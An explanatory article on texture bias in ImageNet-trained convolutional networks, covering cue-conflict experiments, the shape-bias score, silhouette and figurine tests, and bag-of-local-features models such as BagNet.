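# Texture bias in ImageNet convolutional networks: shortcut or valid cue?

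## Shape, texture and how image classifiers were thought to work before 2018

Texture bias is the tendency of an image classifier to identify an object by its surface pattern, where a person would use its shape. The standard illustration is a picture of a cat with elephant skin, which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made by computer from a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant hide in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. People still call the picture a cat, but ResNet-50, a widely used network for recognising objects in photographs, assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant" and nearly all the rest to a lemur and a black swan.

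Most researchers had assumed that such networks recognise objects by shape, so the picture raises the question of which cues a network uses. A cue is a property of the object or scene, such as shape, texture or colour, that carries information about the label. The picture also raises the question of what standard to judge the network by. Elephant hide is excellent evidence of an elephant in almost any real photograph, and a network that relies on it has made no mistake by the measure its designers trained it on.

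Researchers still disagree about whether a preference for texture should be called a shortcut. A shortcut is a decision rule that succeeds on test images from the same source as the training set but fails on tests of what the designers intended. The term comes from machine learning more broadly, as do two related ones. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions that fit the training data. A loophole is a way to meet an objective as literally stated while defeating its purpose.

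### What a convolutional network computes

A convolutional network turns an image into a class label through a stack of layers. The input is a grid of pixels, each with a number for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, 3 by 3 positions in VGG-19, a network used in much of the early work on texture. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each number under it by the matching weight and adds up the products. It repeats this at every position with the same weights, an operation called convolution, and replaces any negative totals with zero. The resulting grid is called a feature map. Its values are high where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge between dark and light. Each layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps, which are the input to the next layer.

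VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers, with 5 pooling layers spaced among them. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) describes how pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the width and height of every map. A few final layers combine the remaining values into one score per class. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, over many passes through a set of labelled photographs, to raise the score of the correct class.

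The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can influence its value. In VGG-19, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels and a unit in the second on 5 by 5, and the receptive field grows faster after each pooling layer. It is 124 pixels wide at the fourth pooling layer and 268 at the fifth, which is wider than the usual 224-pixel input. The last layers could therefore respond to how the parts of a whole animal are arranged. Training may not lead them to do so, because a unit with a wide receptive field can still respond to something small inside it.

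### ImageNet and its accuracy measures

The labelled photographs usually came from ImageNet. The full dataset holds 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). In work on texture bias, though, "ImageNet" nearly always means the subset that the organisers of an annual competition fixed in 2012. That subset has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, with one label per image. The organisers gathered the photographs from Flickr and search engines and paid crowd workers to confirm what each one showed.

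The classes are skewed towards animals. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list has contained 120 breeds ever since. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, count another 269 classes of wild animals. Many of these animals have close relatives on the list with a similar build. Leopards and jaguars, for example, differ more plainly in coat pattern than in outline, so a network that ignored coats would lose useful information. The labels are also less accurate than the organisers believed. They found 5 errors in a check of 1,500 test images, whereas Luccioni and Rolnick, working with ecologists, judged 12% of the wild-animal validation images to be mislabelled.

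The two recurring accuracy measures are top-1 and top-5 accuracy, the complements of top-1 and top-5 error. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) defines top-1 error as the share of test images for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong, and top-5 error as the share for which the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring. The top-5 measure is lenient towards confusions between related classes, because a network that narrows a terrier down to five breeds may still get full credit.

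By this measure, progress was fast. The competition's winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the convolutional network AlexNet won, and to 3.57% with ResNet in 2015 (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). The human error rate usually compared with these is 5.1%, from an annotator who had practised on the validation images. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) notes that fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, were a main source of human error. These error rates do not show whether a network identifies a leopard by its body shape or by its spots.

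### Texture, shape and the Gram matrix

Geirhos and colleagues, following earlier work by Gatys, define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. Fur and elephant hide are textures by this definition, and so is a picture filled with bottles side by side, although a single bottle is not. Global shape is the overall contour of an object and the arrangement of its parts, such as the position of an elephant's ears relative to its trunk and legs. Local shape covers contours and parts that fit in a small patch of the image, such as the curve of an ear tip. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) makes a similar distinction between edge segments with their immediate relations and the way these fit together as a whole.

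Gatys and colleagues wanted a description of texture that a computer could copy, and they built it from the feature maps of VGG-19. Let $F^l_{ik}$ be the value of feature map $i$ in layer $l$ at position $k$. The Gram matrix of that layer has one entry for each pair of maps:

$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik} F^l_{jk}$$

Each entry is the sum of two maps' products at every position, so it is large when two features tend to occur in the same places. Dividing by the number of positions would turn the sum into an average. In both cases, shuffling the positions $k$ in the same way for every map would leave the matrix unchanged. The matrix therefore records that wrinkles and grey patches occur together, but not where in the image. It does preserve some small-scale layout, because each value of $F$ describes a patch as large as the unit's receptive field.

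Gatys and colleagues generated new textures by starting from random noise and gradually adjusting its pixels until its Gram matrices in several layers matched those of the original. Copies of fur or pebbles were hard to tell from the source. In copies of ordinary ImageNet photographs, small regions looked right but the overall arrangement was lost. These intact regions grew larger as the researchers matched more layers.

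This success does not show that ImageNet training makes a network favour texture. Gatys and colleagues found that VGG-19 with random weights failed at the task, but *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) reports good textures from a single layer of untrained filters. The Gram matrix summarises texture well for a wide range of filters, trained or not.

Style transfer, which the same three researchers published in 2016, joins the content of one image to the style of another. It adjusts the pixels of a new image to reduce a weighted sum of two errors:

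$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}$$

The content error compares the feature maps of the new image with those of the content image, position by position, in one of the deeper layers. This keeps contours and parts in place. The style error compares the Gram matrices of the new image with those of the style image, which transfers the style image's surface statistics but not its layout. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two errors. With a cat as the content and elephant hide as the style, the procedure produces an image of the cat with elephant skin.

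### The case for shape

Before 2018, the usual account was that a network's early filters respond to edges, later ones to parts such as wheels or windows, and the last ones to whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis and trace it to two influential 2015 reviews. In one, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton described middle layers that detect parts of familiar objects and later layers that detect objects as combinations of those parts. In the other, Kriegeskorte wrote that a network acquires complex knowledge of the shapes associated with each category. Pictures of what activates individual units supported this account because units in high layers often responded to recognisable parts.

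Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) provided the most thorough behavioural support in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. They tested three ImageNet networks and 30 people on drawings of 61 common objects, each shown in colour, in greyscale and as a solid silhouette. The people saw each picture for a tenth of a second. The networks named 80 to 90% of the colour drawings correctly. Their accuracy fell by about 15% in greyscale and by a further 30% for silhouettes, which was still far above chance. People also did considerably worse on silhouettes, though better than the networks. Some of the networks' errors confused similar shapes, such as "grasshopper" for a bee, but others, such as "whistle" for a lion, had no obvious explanation.

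Kubilius and colleagues then tested similarity judgements with nine invented shapes that can be grouped either by overall proportions or by character (spiky, smooth or cube-like). People group them by character, and the networks' outputs tended to cluster the same way, while those of older and shallower vision models mostly followed the proportions. Letters from six invented fonts gave a similar result. With simple solids, the networks were also more sensitive to the kinds of change people notice most, such as parallel edges starting to converge, than to other kinds of change of the same size.

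These experiments show that the networks contain information about shape and that it can support correct answers. They do not show that shape normally decides the label, and the drop in performance on silhouettes suggests that the networks relied partly on the missing colour and surface detail. The match with human judgement could also be improved. In 2021, *An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity* reported that a model designed specifically for shape predicted people's similarity ratings of new shapes better than object-recognition networks did.

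A second line of support used a test from developmental psychology. In 1988 Landau, Smith and Jones showed two- and three-year-olds, and adults, a small U-shaped object with an invented name. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You’re A Dog* describes it as blue, wooden and about two inches square. The experimenter said "This is a dax," then brought out objects that differed from it in size, material (cloth or sponge instead of wood) or shape, and asked which were also daxes. Children and adults extended the name to objects of the same shape and disregarded size and texture. Psychologists call this preference the shape bias.

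Not every learner extends new names by shape, and the preference can change. Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012), in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, gave a version of the name-extension test to a border collie that reliably knew the names of 43 objects. After ten minutes with a new object, the dog extended its name by size, and after 39 days it tended to extend it by texture. Training can also shift the preference in human infants. Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the Shape of Things*, taught twelve 17-month-olds over seven weeks to attend to what objects do, and the infants came to extend new names by function.

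In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) adapted the test to Inception, another network trained on ImageNet. Each trial used a probe image, an image of an object with the same shape but a different colour, and an image of an object with the same colour but a different shape. In one trial, the probe was a silver tuning fork and the alternatives were a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. The researchers compared the network's last-layer activations for the three images and gave the probe the label of the closer alternative. The shape match was closer in 68% of trials with photographs from Smith's laboratory and in 97% of trials with images the researchers collected from the web.

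They also trained 15 copies of the network that differed only in their random starting weights. On the laboratory photographs, the average preference for shape rose from 0.448 early in training to 0.628 at the end. The preference varied between copies, with a standard deviation of 0.049, even though all the copies had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet.

Ritter and colleagues' study gave the shape hypothesis less support than its headline suggests, because it tested shape only against colour, not texture. Its web images were also a weak test of shape, because a black tuning fork and a silver one are the same kind of object and may resemble each other in more than outline.

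### Early signs to the contrary

Other results fitted the shape hypothesis badly. Ballester and Araújo tested AlexNet and GoogLeNet on hand-drawn sketches in 2016, and Geirhos and colleagues cite the work as evidence that standard networks perform poorly on images that keep shape but lack texture. However, sketches differ from photographs in nearly every statistic, and networks tend to perform poorly after any large change of that kind, so failure on sketches could reflect the unfamiliar medium as much as a dependence on texture.

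By contrast, according to Geirhos and colleagues' summary, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge reported in 2017 that networks still classify texturised photographs perfectly well even when the global shape is completely destroyed. A person would struggle to find the object in such an image. The networks' success may come partly from how these images are made, since the procedure matches statistics inside a network of the same family.

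In their 2015 paper on texture synthesis, Gatys and colleagues computed the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer for every ImageNet training image and trained a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted inputs, to predict the class from that matrix alone. It reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, against 88.6% for the complete VGG-19 on the same image crops, so discarding the positions of the features lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Geirhos and colleagues read this as a hint that local information such as texture might be enough to classify ImageNet images. That inference is not secure, because receptive fields at that layer span the whole image. A single feature could respond to an entire animal, and the Gram matrix would retain it.

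The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because a network may contain enough information about shape to classify many silhouettes and enough about texture to classify images with scrambled layouts. Kubilius and colleagues had removed texture, Gatys and colleagues had removed layout, and Ritter and colleagues had tested shape against colour. None of them had used images in which shape indicated one class and texture another, so none could tell which would determine the label.

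## 2018: images whose shape and texture disagree

In November 2018, Geirhos and colleagues posted results from tests with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as their cat with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these images to ten people and four ImageNet networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), and counted how often the answers matched the shape and how often they matched the texture. People nearly always chose the shape. All four networks classified more images by texture than by shape, with a modest margin for AlexNet and a large one for VGG-16.

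### Tests without a conflict

The researchers began with simpler images, collecting 160 colour photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle, bottle, clock and knife. From these they made greyscale copies, solid black silhouettes and, with an edge-detection program, line drawings. They had to check every silhouette by hand, because software could not distinguish solid parts of an object, such as a car wheel, from holes, such as the one in a doughnut.

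They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. For animals, they used close-ups of fur or hide. For manufactured objects, which rarely have such distinctive surfaces, they used images of many objects of the same kind, such as bottles.

People and networks both recognised nearly all the colour photographs and the textures, and both did about as well on the photographs without colour. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on the line drawings.

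These results fit a preference for texture, but they also fit other explanations. A greyscale photograph contains both shape and texture, so success on it doesn't show which one the network used. Silhouettes and line drawings remove shading and interior detail along with texture, and ImageNet contains almost nothing like them. A network might fail on them because they are unfamiliar, a problem that also affected the earlier work on sketches. Success on the texture images shows that texture can be enough for a correct answer when no whole object is present. It doesn't show whether the network prefers texture when the whole object is visible.

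A cue-conflict image avoids part of this problem. Its shape and texture suggest different answers, so the network has to give one of them more weight. The image is still unfamiliar, but that alone gives no obvious reason to answer "elephant" over "cat".

### Building the images

This comparison works only if the network can recognise each cue on its own. If ResNet-50 could not identify a patch of elephant hide as elephant, its failure to answer "elephant" for a cat with that hide would reveal nothing about its preferences. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used only object and texture images that all four networks classified correctly.

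The rule sets a minimum for each cue but does not make the two equally strong. A network might classify a texture image with near-total confidence and an object image by a narrow margin, and both would pass. The rule also requires that networks recognise the images, but not that people do.

The researchers then combined the images by style transfer, using an object photograph as the content and a texture image as the style. The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations, too many for one person to view in a sitting. The researchers therefore made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. In 16 of those pairings the two categories are the same, for example when a bicycle has the texture of many bicycles packed together. The researchers excluded the 80 images from these pairings because their shape and texture don't conflict,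 which left 1,200 images for the analysis.

### The trials

Each participant sat in a dark cabin with their head on a chin rest. A small square appeared on the screen for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 200 milliseconds, then a mask of random noise for another 200. The mask limits how long the visual system can keep processing the image after it disappears. A four-by-four grid of icons, one for each category, then appeared for 1.5 seconds, and the participant clicked on the category they believed they had seen. The full set of 1,280 images took 47 minutes.

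Participants first practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep after each mistake. The instructions for the main experiment mentioned neither shape nor texture. People could earn a bonus for accuracy in the tests without a conflict between shape and texture, but not in this one, because a cat with elephant skin has no correct label. The experiment therefore measures preference rather than accuracy.

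The networks received the same images at the same resolution. Many ImageNet classes are narrower than the 16 categories shown as icons on the grid, so the researchers mapped them onto those categories. An answer of "tabby cat", for example, counted as "cat".

### The shape-bias score

Geirhos and colleagues summarised the answers in a single number, which later work calls the shape bias or shape-bias score:

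$$\text{shape-bias score} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

An observer who always chose by shape would score 100%, and one who always chose by texture would score 0%. The score excludes answers that match neither cue. The ten people scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

AlexNet came fairly close to an even split between shape and texture, while VGG-16 chose texture almost five times as often as shape. Even AlexNet fell 53 points short of the human score, a much larger gap than any between the networks.

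A second laboratory's results show how the score works, because they include the raw percentages. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested their own copies of several networks on the same 1,200 images. To get an answer in one of the 16 categories, they added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes belonging to each category and took the highest total. Their ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of cases and the texture in 48.4%. The score is then

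$$\frac{11.7}{11.7 + 48.4} = \frac{11.7}{60.1} \approx 19.5\%$$

The remaining 39.9% of answers, for about 480 of the 1,200 images, named some third category and count for nothing. The same calculation for two of the other networks gives:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.4% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 28.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
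| VGG-16 | 7.6% | 60.1% | 32.3% | 11.2% |

The three networks rank in the same order as in the original experiment, but their scores are lower, AlexNet's by almost 15 points. The two laboratories used different implementations of AlexNet, so its shape bias depends on which implementation is tested. A difference of a few points between networks from different laboratories means little.

Because the score is a ratio, it can also hide large differences in behaviour. Hermann and colleagues trained one AlexNet in the usual way, with class labels, and another mainly to recognise altered copies of the same photograph as alike. Their scores were 29.8% and 29.9%, but the first named the shape in 17.5% of cases and the second in 12.6%. The second gave an answer that matched neither cue more than half the time. A network can also raise its score without naming the shape more often. The score of the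 ResNet-50 in the table would rise from 19.5% to 50% if it named the texture in only 11.7% of cases and replaced the rest of its texture answers with answers that matched neither cue.

Blind guessing among the 16 categories would also produce a score of about 50%, because a guess is as likely to match the shape as the texture. All four networks in the original experiment scored below that level, so confusion does not explain their preference for texture. They also made some use of shape. Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 gave an answer other than the texture in 51.6% of cases. About 23% of those answers matched the shape, compared with the roughly 7% expected if it had picked them at random from the other 15 categories.

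Researchers have since disputed both the images and the score, but the score remained the usual way to compare networks for years afterwards.

### Controls on the human side

The human score could reflect how people understood the task. Someone asked what a picture shows might naturally answer "a cat" even after noticing the elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two more groups of ten people. They told one group to ignore the texture and click on the shape, and the other to do the opposite.

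The group told to go by shape answered almost exactly as the original group had, which suggests that the original participants were already going by shape without being told to. The group told to go by texture still favoured shape substantially and was slower, with a median response time of 942 milliseconds compared with 828 in the original experiment. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people find it extremely difficult to disregard shape even when they try.

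Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data from the texture group and found that its members named the right texture in only 14.2% of trials, where guessing would give 6.25%. They took this as a sign of a problem with the images. People may have been unable to ignore the cat's shape, but they may also have been unable to recognise elephant skin in the fifth of a second they had to look, after style transfer had fitted it to a cat. Participants in the earlier test had recognised the original texture images, but those showed undistorted texture across the whole frame.

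This difference affects how to interpret people's score of 95.9%. If the textures were hard for people to identify, the score reflects that difficulty as well as their preference, and the gap between people and networks is partly due to a difference in what each could recognize in the image. The instruction experiment cannot separate these explanations. Asking people to identify the textures after style transfer, but without a competing object shape, would have come closer to doing so.

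### Controls on the network side

Another concern is that style transfer uses features that a network, usually VGG-19, learned from ImageNet. As Hermann and colleagues point out, the images are therefore not independent of the networks being tested. Style transfer may produce textures with the statistics ImageNet networks respond to, whether or not a person would see elephant hide in them. VGG-16, which has a similar design to VGG-19, did have the lowest score in the original experiment, as one would expect if this concern were valid. But ResNet-50 has a quite different design and scored only five points higher, so similarity to VGG-19 probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

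Geirhos and colleagues checked this with images made without a network. They filled black silhouettes with texture images, as if cutting a cat out of elephant hide. For variety, they rotated each of the 48 textures to ten angles. Thirty-two people took part, more than in any other experiment, and each saw 160 images with no silhouette repeated.

People again favoured shape, but the networks favoured texture less strongly than they did with style transfer. The researchers advise caution because a filled silhouette separates shape and texture less cleanly than style transfer does. For example, a cat-shaped cut-out from a picture of many bottles contains whole bottles, each with its own shape. The weaker result still shows that the strength of a network's preference depends on how one makes the conflict. This limits how far one can generalise the low scores of ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which come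 from one method.

In the other controls, Geirhos and colleagues used the same style-transfer images to test a very deep network (ResNet-152), a very wide one (DenseNet-121) and a heavily compressed one (SqueezeNet). All three favoured texture, so the preference was not limited to the four original designs.

They also compared two copies of ResNet-101, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Open Images, another large set of labelled photographs. Open Images has its own class list, which includes 15 of the 16 categories directly and the last as "computer keyboard". The two copies showed a similar preference for texture, so a quirk of ImageNet's class list, such as its 120 dog breeds, is unlikely to be the sole cause. The result does not rule out training on photographs as a cause, because both networks learned from ordinary photographs, in which elephant hide nearly always belongs to an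 elephant.

In their discussion, Geirhos and colleagues suggested that ImageNet networks may be taking a "shortcut". They compared this to Occam's razor, since a network that can classify the training images by texture doesn't need to learn much else. This explanation is a conjecture, though the cue-conflict experiment did establish that these networks favored texture over shape on these images.

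### Filled silhouettes, figurines and outlines

About a week after Geirhos and colleagues posted their results, four psychologists, Baker, Lu, Erlikhman and Kellman, published a study of the same question, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. The study used no style transfer and let the networks choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Their first experiment resembles the filled-silhouette control. They took 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects, and filled each with the surface of something else. The set included a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, a camel with zebra stripes and an aeroplane covered in otter fur. Pilot tests indicated that people readily named all the shapes.

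VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 of the 40 images, the texture for 4, and neither for the other 31. For the otter-fur aeroplane, its first choice was "hatchet", followed by "nail" and "hook". Because so few first choices matched either cue, the researchers also compared the probabilities the network gave to the shape and texture labels. The texture label was more probable for 23 images and the shape label for 17.

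*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), a later paper from the same group, reports that the networks in this experiment classified by texture when the cues conflicted. The original counts are more even. A shape-bias score based on first choices would be 5 out of 9, or 56%, which slightly favours shape, but nine answers are far too few to trust. Comparing probabilities instead gives 17 out of 40, or 42.5%. In 2018 the researchers concluded that texture appeared to be about as strong a cue as shape.

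The overall count also obscures a large difference between manufactured objects and animals. The shape label was more probable than the texture label in 14 of 20 images of manufactured objects, but in only 3 of 20 images of animals. The average probability of the shape label was 17.9% for manufactured objects and 1.75% for animals, while the average for the texture label was between 3% and 4% in both groups.

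Baker and colleagues offered several explanations. A sofa can have any upholstery, so its texture is a poor guide to its class, whereas leopards all have similar coats. Animals' outlines also change as they move. Alternatively, the network may respond to small pieces of contour, which identify a hammer or a French horn more readily than they distinguish one four-legged animal from another. If either of the first two explanations is right, the network has learned which cue is reliable for which class, and that is hard to call a defect.

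The next experiments removed the natural texture. The researchers collected photographs of 20 glass figurines, and neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet ranked the right label first for any of them. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass polar bear "can opener". The right label was in its top five for only two figurines, a shark and a grand piano, and it then failed on five other glass pianos. But glass has a conspicuous look of its own, and several of the wrong answers were glass or metal kitchenware, so these images are closer to a test of shape against the look of glass than to a test of shape alone.

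The networks did no better on outline drawings, which have no misleading surface texture. VGG-19's first choice was again wrong for all 40 outlines, and its top five included the correct answer for only two. Its top five included "envelope" for 19 of the 40, probably because envelopes are also white with thin dark lines.

VGG-19 did much better when the same 40 outlines were filled with solid black instead of the wrong textures. The right label was among its top five for 20 of them, up from 8 in the first experiment, and was its first choice for 12. The network could therefore use the contours of many objects once the conflicting texture was gone. The silhouette's colour also mattered. The number with the right label in the top five fell to 7 for white figures on black and to 9 for red figures on white, where the top five for a cannon included "fire engine".

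### Local and global shape

The errors on the silhouettes led Baker and colleagues to a more specific hypothesis, that the network might be responding to local shape and disregarding global shape. For example, VGG-19 classified their drawing of a bear, which had mostly straight edges, as objects such as a warplane, a stretcher or a studio couch. These objects also have straight edges, though their overall shapes are unlike a bear's.

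They tested this on six silhouettes that VGG-19 could identify: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. First they cut up each silhouette and rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall form but kept most of the local contours. VGG-19's top five labels still included the right one for five of the six images, and it labeled the shirt "sweatshirt". Ten people who saw each rearranged image for one second identified 23% of them, compared with 97% of intact silhouettes. With unlimited time, they identified 37% of the rearranged images.

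Then the researchers kept the overall form but gave the contour a saw-toothed edge. People identified 92% of these images after one second. VGG-19's top five labels never included the right one, which ranked 96th on average.

The contrast between people and the network is striking, and it runs in opposite directions in the two halves of the experiment, but it rests on six images and one network. Scrambling also hurt the network's performance, since the average probability of the right label was 2.26 times as high for the intact silhouettes. The jagged edges may have added a misleading texture as well as removing local shape. VGG-19 often labelled these images as poodles or curly-coated retrievers, perhaps because the teeth resembled curly fur. If so, part of the failure came from the new texture rather than from an inability to use the overall form.

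Baker and colleagues concluded that networks trained for object recognition do not appear to represent global shape at all. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence allows, because a network may contain information about shape that stronger cues override when it classifies an image. They raise this possibility themselves and call it "the latency problem". Their silhouettes and scrambled images reduce the worry by removing the stronger cues, but the researchers still examined only the network's final outputs.

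### Where the two studies agree

The two groups' results are most directly comparable on filled silhouettes, which both used. Both found that the networks' preference for texture on these images was moderate, and weaker than the style-transfer scores would suggest. Both also found that networks struggled with outline drawings that people recognised easily. By the end of 2018, the broad finding that ImageNet networks give texture much more weight than people do was well supported, because the two groups had used different images, different sets of possible answers and partly different networks. The size of the effect was less certain, because it changed with the method and, in Baker and colleagues' data, with the kind of object.

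Baker and colleagues suspected that convolutional networks would not learn to classify by global shape alone, even if trained on images chosen for that purpose, but said that only experiments could settle the question. Geirhos and colleagues had already trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph is redrawn in the style of a random painting, and reported that it did learn to classify by shape.

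These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups meant different things by shape. Style transfer preserves both the cat's outline and smaller shapes, such as the point of an ear or the curve of a paw. A network that recognised only the smaller shapes could name the cat, and its answer would count towards the shape-bias score just as much as one based on the whole animal.

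## 2019: how much of ImageNet small patches can solve

Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify images using only small details. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, they altered ResNet-50 to make networks called BagNets, in which no unit's receptive field was wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. In tests by Geirhos and colleagues, including Brendel and Bethge, the 33-pixel version reached 86.4% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

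### How a BagNet classifies an image

The name comes from bag-of-features methods, which were among the most successful approaches to object recognition before deep learning. These methods classified an image by counting how often each of a fixed list of small visual patterns occurred in it, regardless of position. They reached at most about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

A BagNet works in a similar way but learns its own patterns. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which combine the feature maps at a single position without widening the receptive field. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) describes the 33-pixel version as keeping a 3-by-3 filter only in the first block of each stage. The network is as deep as ResNet-50, so it can still compute complicated features, but only of a small patch.

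For each patch $x_p$, the network computes a list of 2,048 numbers, $f(x_p)$. It multiplies them by a list of weights $w_c$ for class $c$ and adds up the products, which gives the evidence for that class in that patch. The score for the whole image is the average over all $N$ patches:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities: $P(c) = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$.

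Suppose that the picture of a cat with elephant skin had only three patches and two possible labels, with these invented values for the evidence:

| Patch | Evidence for "cat" | Evidence for "elephant" |
|---|---|---|
| Tip of the ear | 5 | 1 |
| Hide on the back | 0 | 4 |
| Hide on the leg | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 1.67 | 3 |

The probability of "elephant" is $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{1.67})$, or about 79%. The ear tip provides the strongest evidence of any single patch, but the hide covers more of the picture. Reordering the three patches would not change either average, so their arrangement cannot affect the answer. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would.

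### Accuracy with small patches

The top-5 figures below and the top-1 figure for ResNet-50 come from Geirhos and colleagues. The top-1 figures for the BagNets come from Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Brendel and Bethge report slightly higher top-5 figures, 80.5% for 17-pixel patches, which they describe as AlexNet's level, and 87.6% for 33-pixel patches.

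| Network | Share of the image in one patch | Top-5 accuracy | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.2% | 70.0% | 41.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 0.6% | 80.3% | 55.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 92.9% | 76.1% |

BagNet-33 trails ResNet-50 by 6.5 points in top-5 accuracy but by almost 15 in top-1, so small patches may often be enough to identify a dog but not its breed.

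The missing wider view may not explain the whole gap, because a 1-by-1 filter also has fewer weights than a 3-by-3 one. *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022) avoids this problem by training an unaltered ResNet-50 on patches cut from the photographs. Top-1 accuracy was 66.5% with 64-pixel patches, 72.4% with 96-pixel patches and 74.7% with 128-pixel patches, compared with 78.4% for full images. With 96-pixel patches, four times as much training raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 72.4%, so the wider view seems to add a few points that longer training cannot. However, a 128-pixel patch covers a third of the image and can contain most of an object.

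BagNets also address a question left open by the Gram-matrix classifier of Gatys and colleagues, which nearly matched the full VGG-19 but could use features as wide as the image. The classifier's accuracy rose from layer to layer. Deeper layers have both more complex features and wider receptive fields, so either could explain the rise. A BagNet is deep but has small receptive fields, and its accuracy shows that complex features of small patches are enough for most of the task.

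Gatys and colleagues had themselves offered an explanation that did not involve texture. Object recognition requires identifying an object but not locating it, so they expected a network to represent an object's identity in a form that a classifier can use regardless of the object's position.

Researchers have since tried patch-limited networks on other tasks, mainly because it is easy to trace how much each patch contributed to the answer. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) divided chest X-rays into an 8-by-8 grid and had a network score each square separately for 14 labels, then averaged the scores. The network achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the same network given the whole image. On this measure, random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation of positive and negative cases scores 1. The labels include an enlarged heart,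 which one might expect to require a wider view, though the overall figure could hide a loss on a single label.

*This actually looks like that* (2024) reports that a BagNet-based network with 33-pixel patches detected fatty deposits on retinal scans about as well as ResNet-50. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) combines small patches with a wider view by joining a BagNet to a transformer, a type of network that normally exchanges information between all parts of an image.

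In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) instead removed that exchange from a transformer and trained it on ImageNet and other datasets. The final score is a sum of contributions from separate patches, as in a BagNet, but the weight of each patch depends on what the others contain. They also merged neighbouring patches partway through the network because this made it more capable. Merging widened the area of the image behind each contribution.

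These results support the claim that small patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet images. Geirhos and colleagues concluded from the BagNet and Gram-matrix results that texture recognition alone could, in principle, solve ImageNet. This is a further claim, because it treats the useful information in the patches as texture. The results don't establish whether ordinary networks rely only on small patches, since a network may also use information from larger regions even when small patches would be enough.

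### Whether ordinary networks rely on small patches

Brendel and Bethge found that the class scores of VGG-16 had a correlation of 0.70 with those of BagNet-9, 0.79 with BagNet-17 and 0.88 with BagNet-33. They treated this as only a first hint, because networks can arrive at similar scores by different means. BagNet-33 and ordinary networks also tended to do well and badly on the same classes, but that is weak evidence because some classes are hard for any classifier.

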